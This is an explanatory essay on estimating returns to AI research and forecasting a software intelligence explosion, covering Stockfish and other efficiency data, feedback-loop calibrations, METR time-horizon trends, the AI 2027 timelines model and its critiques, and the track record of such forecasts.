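Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the wrong value of r when growth is not balanced. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error in the case of Stockfish, a chess program. Between 2013 and 2024 its algorithmic efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year. Research effort, measured by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform, grew by 23 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the whole research equation to 255 readings of efficiency, λ was 0.39, β was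 0.48 and r was only 0.83.

With those values, efficiency on a balanced path would have grown by about 19 per cent a year. Actual growth was 55 per cent, far above that, so the growth rate should have been falling by about a sixth each year. Such a decline can be hard to see in noisy data, and these data also contain a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

The error goes the other way when effort suddenly grows faster, as it might when AI joins the research. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. Effort then starts to grow ninefold a year. Efficiency grows only fourfold in the first year, and dividing its growth rate by that of effort gives an estimate of 0.63 for r. Just as AI began to drive the loop, a forecaster could conclude from this estimate that the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

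Steady growth makes the estimate of the ratio λ/β more reliable but leaves less evidence that effort causes progress. In the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, effort and technology rose so nearly in step that 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that effort had no effect in these data, but they could in the chess data.

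### Counting the effort

The ratio also depends on whose work counts as effort. For chess, a forecaster could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts near zero. If efficiency doubles every year, r is 1 when the count also doubles every year but 0.5 when it quadruples. Effort may also grow because a field looks promising, so progress may attract researchers as well as result from their work.

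As with chips, some progress comes from other fields. Erdil and colleagues recall that Bloom's team left out the falling price of light because they could not count all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. If a field's ratio is 1.2 but a third of its progress came from techniques developed elsewhere, the return to its own research is 0.8.

Whether a forecaster should remove the borrowed part of r depends on whether its source will keep contributing. If computer vision borrows from language research and AI automates both, the borrowing can continue. But gains from a growing supply of compute for experiments stop once the stock of chips is fixed, so an r that includes them is too high for forecasting a software intelligence explosion.

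### Most ranges include 1

The table shows estimates for five kinds of software. Each range covers the middle 90 per cent of the probability, and the range for chess is calculated from the estimate's standard error of 0.15.

| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r from the fitted model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
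| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Linear programming finds the best plan under simple constraints, reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be true. Only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the data behind it are poor. To get the growth rate, Erdil and colleagues combined one paper's finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for chips.

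For every field except chess, only a single average rate of efficiency growth was available, and effort was measured by the number of people publishing papers. The estimates for these fields therefore start from a deliberately wide prior, which puts r between 0.03 and 38, and update it on that growth rate. This narrows the range a great deal, but the result still depends partly on the choice of prior.

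Davidson and Houlden estimate r for AI software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought explains that the evidence starts with these same efficiency estimates. Better software also gives AI new abilities, which raises the figure, while scarce compute for experiments lowers it. If λ is 1, each doubling of software would take 2.8 times as long as the one before when r is 0.4, and 61 per cent as long when r is 3.6.

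Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also consider two obstacles, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the cost of experiments, and find possible ways around both. Forethought gives their range for r as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited experiments. Both this range and the one for Tadepalli's efficiency returns include 1.

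This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the estimates share data and authors. For example, GATE's figure of 1.25 also relies heavily on chess, and it exceeds the Stockfish estimate of 0.83 mainly because GATE's β is lower.

### A forecast from an uncertain r

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined effect of better software and more compute in a recent year, but in the forecast better software alone has to produce it.

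The 60 per cent forecast is higher than Forethought's probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop accelerates. The two figures are compatible because the forecast also depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start. If software has been improving threefold a year and compute 4.5-fold, three years of combined progress is equivalent to a 2,500-fold improvement in software. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, r is 0.83, so progress starts to slow immediately. But if automation initially makes software progress 11 times faster, the 2,500-fold improvement still arrives within a year.

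The forecast also requires assumptions about how far software is from its limits and how well many researchers can work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

### How strong the loop is today

An r measured from human research tells a forecaster what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is already. They start from the rule that growth accelerates when the loops add up to more than 1. With the direct loop and the loop through AI capability, the condition is

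(1 − β) + λ × a × b > 1,

where b is the percentage by which 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability, and a is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability raises research effort. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × a × b > 1.

Full automation is the case in which a × b is 1.

For r, they divide a threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency by a threefold yearly growth in research effort, which gives 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 points on this index, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, b is 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

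They have almost no direct evidence for this last quantity, so they make a rough estimate from engineers' reports. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent multiply to about four, so each point was worth about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop is therefore

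1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

### Why 0.6 could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the loop's strength between 0.1 and 0.3. Research effort also rises by less than engineering productivity, because research needs compute as well as people. If salaries account for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the loop's strength is about 0.2. A smaller problem is that the fourfold figure comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

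The effect may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite a comparison of decisions in AI research in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

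The choice of efficiency estimate matters as much as the survey. The table keeps the other inputs the same, including growth in research effort and the 9 per cent figure.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Rise in research effort needed per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
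| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The index scores finished models, so an efficiency estimate for the whole training process would match it better than one for pretraining alone. Using Epoch AI's tenfold figure in the calibration is by itself enough to reverse the conclusion. The first two rows show the opposite risk. If gains depend on scale, better algorithms may also raise capability by less than 6.5 points per unit.

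Effort is also changing quickly. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this rise out of their growth rate because they don't know how much laboratories spend on internal coding, and because their efficiency data predate the change. A share can grow a hundredfold only if it starts at 1 per cent or less, so it was probably still small for much of that period. But its later growth could have a large effect, and the sudden change takes research off the balanced path that the estimate of r assumes.

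### Estimating the loop from spending

Spending on AI researchers offers a way to estimate a without asking engineers how productive they feel. From the rule that an input's elasticity equals its share of research spending, Cunningham and colleagues derive

a = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI,

where γ measures how much better each AI researcher becomes with one more index point. Older data on the trade-off between training a model and running it put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies.

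By this formula, running AI would have to account for between half and all of research spending for the loop to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At a tenth of spending, the loop would be only 0.1 to 0.2. The estimates of γ are out of date and come from two studies of different tasks, and the formula assumes that spending shares will still measure elasticities as AI improves. Still, the formula shows why it would be useful to know what share of research spending goes on running AI.

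The calibration also leaves out algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run finished models. These let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, which adds a second loop that could push the total over 1 even if the first loop alone is below 1. METR tested how useful this extra AI labour is by having agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept making progress at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. This suggests that the second loop is weak at present, although the agents' results come from a single run on one kind of task.

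### What laboratories could publish

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the training compute of models released since 2024, because most estimates of efficiency growth become uncertain around then. They also want companies to report research spending separately for staff, data, experiments and running AI, and to count researchers and engineers separately. Figures for total spending would help, but only with a price index designed for AI research, because compute gets cheaper every year relative to salaries.

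To measure how capability affects research, they want controlled trials in which researchers work with a better or worse model. Existing studies usually compare working with AI to working without it. Suppose an old model makes a team three times as productive as it would be without AI, and its successor makes it 3.3 times as productive. The improvement raised productivity by 10 per cent, but a study comparing the successor with no AI would find a factor of 3.3. They also ask for data on the share of technical advances that AI produces, and for results on the training problems laboratories face rather than on benchmarks.

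### A reproduction number for research

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / h.

Here a is how much better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and h (σ in Burtsev's notation) is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, while below 1 its effect dies out. If half the gains are held up in human review or fail safety tests, R is half what it would otherwise be.

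For the research equation, Burtsev's R is the same quantity as the r × a × b of Cunningham and colleagues, and in a fully automated laboratory it equals r. Burtsev notes that they independently found a closely related condition. R is no easier to measure than r × a × b, and he uses it to compare scenarios without estimating its present value.

His model adds a delay of τ years between an improvement and the faster research it leads to. A small improvement then grows at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ a year, however many chips or researchers a company adds. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. A company could therefore cross the threshold of R = 1 long before anyone could tell from its benchmark scores. More chips could also speed up progress while R stayed below 1, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

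Burtsev also applies the idea to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement at either of two laboratories later returns 0.7 per cent to that laboratory and 0.4 per cent to the other. Each has an R of 0.7 on its own. But when both improve by 1 per cent, each gets back 1.1 per cent, so together they are above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated their figure of 0.6 from productivity reports by one company's engineers, so it would miss gains that spread to competitors and come back as better methods.

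## The shape of the curve and the forecasting record

Benchmark scores may not show that progress has become self-sustaining, so forecasters with only past scores must choose which curve to fit to them. Even if they choose a simple exponential, they must decide which years to include. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. After one year of growth at these rates, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 58, 110 or 275 hours, which is about 1.5, 2.8 or 6.9 working weeks of 40 hours.

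All three forecasts assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. But doublings might get harder, or they might get easier, for example because someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. The table gives the horizon in hours, starting from 16 hours with a first doubling of 131 days.

| Length of each doubling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
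|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 96 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Constant | 110 | 760 | 5,300 |
| 10% shorter than the last | 137 | 3,400 | 2.3 million |

After one year, the choice of shape matters much less than the choice of doubling time. After three years it matters more, and soon afterwards the bottom row reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then

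time for n doublings = T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d).

When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time of T/(1−d), which here is 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. The research loop with r above 1 behaves the same way, but there the modeller derives the acceleration from assumptions about research, whereas here the forecaster assumes it directly.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. One of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a leading company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI system able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

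Their simpler method extends METR's trend from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80 per cent of the time, starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, though his 80 per cent range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose six weeks. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45 per cent that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent that each would take longer.

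With Lifland's central values, the constant curve reaches ten years of work after 73 months, in 2031, and the accelerating curve reaches it after 37 months, in 2028. The model's assumption that AI speeds up research along the way brings both dates forward. A later post, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gives the resulting dates as September 2028 for constant doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones.

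The second method estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The median forecasts were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. After allowing for influences outside the models, these became 2030, 2028 and 2033. The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was among the likeliest single years but earlier than all three overall medians.

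### An infinite horizon from any starting point

The most detailed criticism came from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It pointed out that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, T/(1−d), doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. A Reddit user ran the simulation with 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

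titotal also objected that the "exponential" version accelerates too, because the model adds faster AI-assisted research to every version. Run backwards, the formula for this speed-up implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster.

The model also fit past data poorly. METR had 11 data points, and the model's central accelerating curve missed most of the early ones. titotal then fitted two three-parameter curves of his own, which matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon, while the other, which accelerates more gently, reached a horizon of a few months.

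To show how much freedom a forecaster has, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. They reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder at these dates:

| Curve | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
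| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doublings at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The top row now looks wrong, since in August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was still forecasting when AI would automate coding.

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, assuming a ceiling a third above the best human's score. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve flattened near the current score. The simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen instead of the fitted curve, though Lifland said the curve had informed those dates.

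Supporters of the scenario had been comparing new AI systems with a graph of its prediction. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, but the model used 10 per cent. Lifland confirmed that the graph did not come from the model, so a new data point that fell on the line was no evidence for the model's forecast.

### What the forecasters corrected and what they kept

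The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged a bug in the speed-up from AI research. In a typical case, the code multiplied the pace of research by 3.1 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.9. Fixing this moved the median by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

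The group nevertheless concluded that it should have given accelerating horizons more weight. Its main argument is that time horizons measure tasks by how long people need for them, so an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Growth at a constant doubling time never reaches one. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. If the horizon measured a task's difficulty, some tasks would always be too hard, but on METR's definition the AI system only has to do as well as people.

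The argument supports acceleration at some point but doesn't establish when. Doubling times could stay constant until AI could handle projects lasting several years, and only then shorten. The group also accepts that even a superintelligent system might have a very long but finite horizon. Its second argument is that long projects depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between projects. Lifland expects this to produce substantial acceleration once horizons reach weeks or months.

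The group has a good answer to the point about nanoseconds. If doublings get easier because AI systems become more capable, a system with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Under the 10 per cent rule, growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings and 160 years. The Reddit user changed the starting horizon but not the doubling time, and so described a different theory from the one the forecasters hold.

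But this answer makes the forecast depend even more on how quickly doublings get easier. Lifland tried to estimate d from his own coding experience. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after more than five years with a d of 0.93, but after 15 months with a d of 0.7. The group chose 0.92 for its next model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

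The shape also depends on how capability is measured. Lifland expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, while the time horizon of the same AI systems accelerates toward infinity.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's new model, released in December 2025, forecasts three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend as a function of effective compute instead of time, so the horizon grows more slowly if compute growth slows. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. In the third, AI does all of the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

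The inputs are human staff, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and training compute. Once AI does all the coding, experiments become the main limit, so further progress depends mostly on research taste. With Lifland's central values and no growth in compute, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last, so better taste alone would not sustain acceleration. In 38 per cent of the simulations, however, the doublings got shorter.

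With central values, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one with accelerating doublings. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
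| New values for other parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The first change partly corrects a structural mistake. In the old model, AI that doubled the pace of software research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, as if β in the research equation were zero. The old model also counted only labour as a source of software progress, and the third change adds another input. The group says that such modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

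The shape of the curve still matters. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, replacing accelerating doublings with doublings of constant length delays the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If each constant doubling takes four months, close to the pace since 2024, the forecast date is 2030.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update moved both forecasts slightly earlier again. It also considered evidence besides the time horizon, namely AI companies' revenue and measurements of how much AI speeds up their staff.

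### Two thousand years of world output

Economists were fitting curves that reach infinity long before anyone measured time horizons. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer found that for most of history the world's population grew faster as it got larger. He explained this with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a curve of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and the fitted model's median path reaches infinity in 2047.

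Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses Roodman's data to calculate how long world output took to double at different dates:

| Year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 539 |
| 1820 | 223 |
| 1870 | 83 |
| 1913 | 33 |
| 1940 | 31 |
| 1962 | 26 |
| 1977 | 15 |
| 2000 | 23 |
| 2019 | 19 |

In these figures, the doubling time fell about 2.5-fold with each doubling up to 1913. If that had continued, the next doublings would have taken 13 years, then 5, then 2, and output would have reached infinity in about 1935. Instead, the next doubling took 31 years. Kremer's loop had weakened because richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more people to have ideas. A curve fitted to output alone has no variable for this change.

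Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions the earlier data as well. Estimates of output before about 1500 rest largely on guesses about population, so the apparent smooth acceleration over thousands of years may reflect those guesses as much as actual growth. Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that growth was roughly steady for long periods and jumped at the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In Davidson's table, too, the doubling time hardly shortened between 3000 BC and AD 1100.

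Robin Hanson had already proposed such a history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided the past into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with a constant growth rate about a hundred times that of the era before. His account also allows for an enormous acceleration, since output would double within days or weeks if another era followed the same pattern. But the growth rate within one era doesn't indicate when the next will begin, so the account is much less useful for predicting when an acceleration will happen.

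### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of AI can be wrong about compute, capability or economic output, and success with one is weak evidence about the others. The whole-economy models give examples for compute and economic output. For capability, the fullest test is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, compared the scenario with results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems.

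| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023): AGI in about 2040 | Compute and algorithms both improved faster than the model assumed |
| GATE (2025): optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025 | Approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 |
| AI 2027 (2025): 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 80% in August 2025, 82% in late September |
| AI 2027: pace of progress on all its quantitative measures | About 65% of the forecast pace by early 2026 |
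| GATE: world output grows by 23% in 2027 | Not yet due |

The Full Takeoff Model underestimated the inputs to AI, while GATE overestimated them. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data on compute and algorithms, the Full Takeoff Model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is about a decade earlier than its original date, with no change to the feedback loops. GATE's investment figure was at least 25 times what the world spent even a year later. The figure is the optimal choice of the model's planner rather than a prediction of what investors would do, but the model's forecasts of compute and growth depend on it.

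The near miss on SWE-bench is less impressive than it looks, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training. The 65 per cent figure is more informative because it covers many measures. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, close to Kokotajlo's present median. But progress in the scenario speeds up later, and 2025 was too early to test that.

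The scenario's accuracy also varied across the measures within that average. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast, but that the scenario had done badly on how much AI speeds up research, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up AI was already providing in 2025. Fast-growing revenue is therefore poor evidence that the research loop is equally strong.

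Other forecasters have erred in both directions. The people surveyed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* overestimated that year's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI points out that people may expect human-level AI late either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they expect fast progress but doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. High scores are evidence against only the first group's forecast.

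*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed the eight major predictions of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judged three to be on track and one clearly wrong, and left the other four open. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade, was more about competition between companies than about the growth of compute or capability.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic output have hardly any track record yet, and no forecast of explosive growth in the world economy has come true. Davidson planned to measure the speed of the economic transition starting from the first year in which AI pushed world growth above 5 per cent, compared with a recent average of about 3 per cent.

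### One year ahead and ten years ahead

The time horizon allows a fair comparison of simple extrapolations over one year. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was about one hour at a 50 per cent success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, it was about 12 hours. Forecasters in spring 2025 could have extended the one-hour figure in several ways:

| Rule available in spring 2025 | Forecast after one year |
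|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months (AI 2027's central value) | 6.3 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 7.7 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (METR's trend for 2024–25) | 10.8 hours |

The long-run trend was clearly too slow. The other three forecasts are within a factor of two of the outcome, which is about the size of METR's measurement error. Adding acceleration to the 4.5-month rule changed the forecast by less than an hour and a half, so the result can't distinguish between doublings getting easier and a year of steady but faster growth.

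How fast progress appears also depends on the success rate used to measure it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project found that horizons at 80 per cent reliability, which its forecasts use, had grown more slowly than its central values implied. Kokotajlo also suggested that the faster trend since 2024 may be temporary, because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning but can't keep expanding it as fast once it takes up most of their training compute.

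Over one or two years, a structural model has little advantage over a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Its extra variables change slowly, and errors in them can make the forecast worse, as the bug in AI 2027's model did. A structural model is more useful when the forecaster expects an input to change. The AI Futures Model can be used to forecast what happens if compute growth halves or AI takes over most research, which a straight line doesn't show.

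Simple extrapolation over ten years can produce absurd results. The AI Futures Project notes that the leading AI companies' revenue is about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the output of the world economy. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but adds that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has, which for time horizons means another six or seven years.

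Structural models avoid that absurdity, but nobody has been able to test their long-range dates. With its default values, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, close to the date from the updated Full Takeoff Model. The two models share many assumptions about compute and automation, so their agreement adds little evidence. The AI Futures Project says that older forecasts based on the computing power of the brain have a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, for example, predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, though those dates have not yet passed. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and later changed the date to 2040.

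A longer record would help to distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one, but measurement may stop before the record is long enough. Longer tasks cost METR far more to build, because it has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or had begun to accelerate towards infinity.
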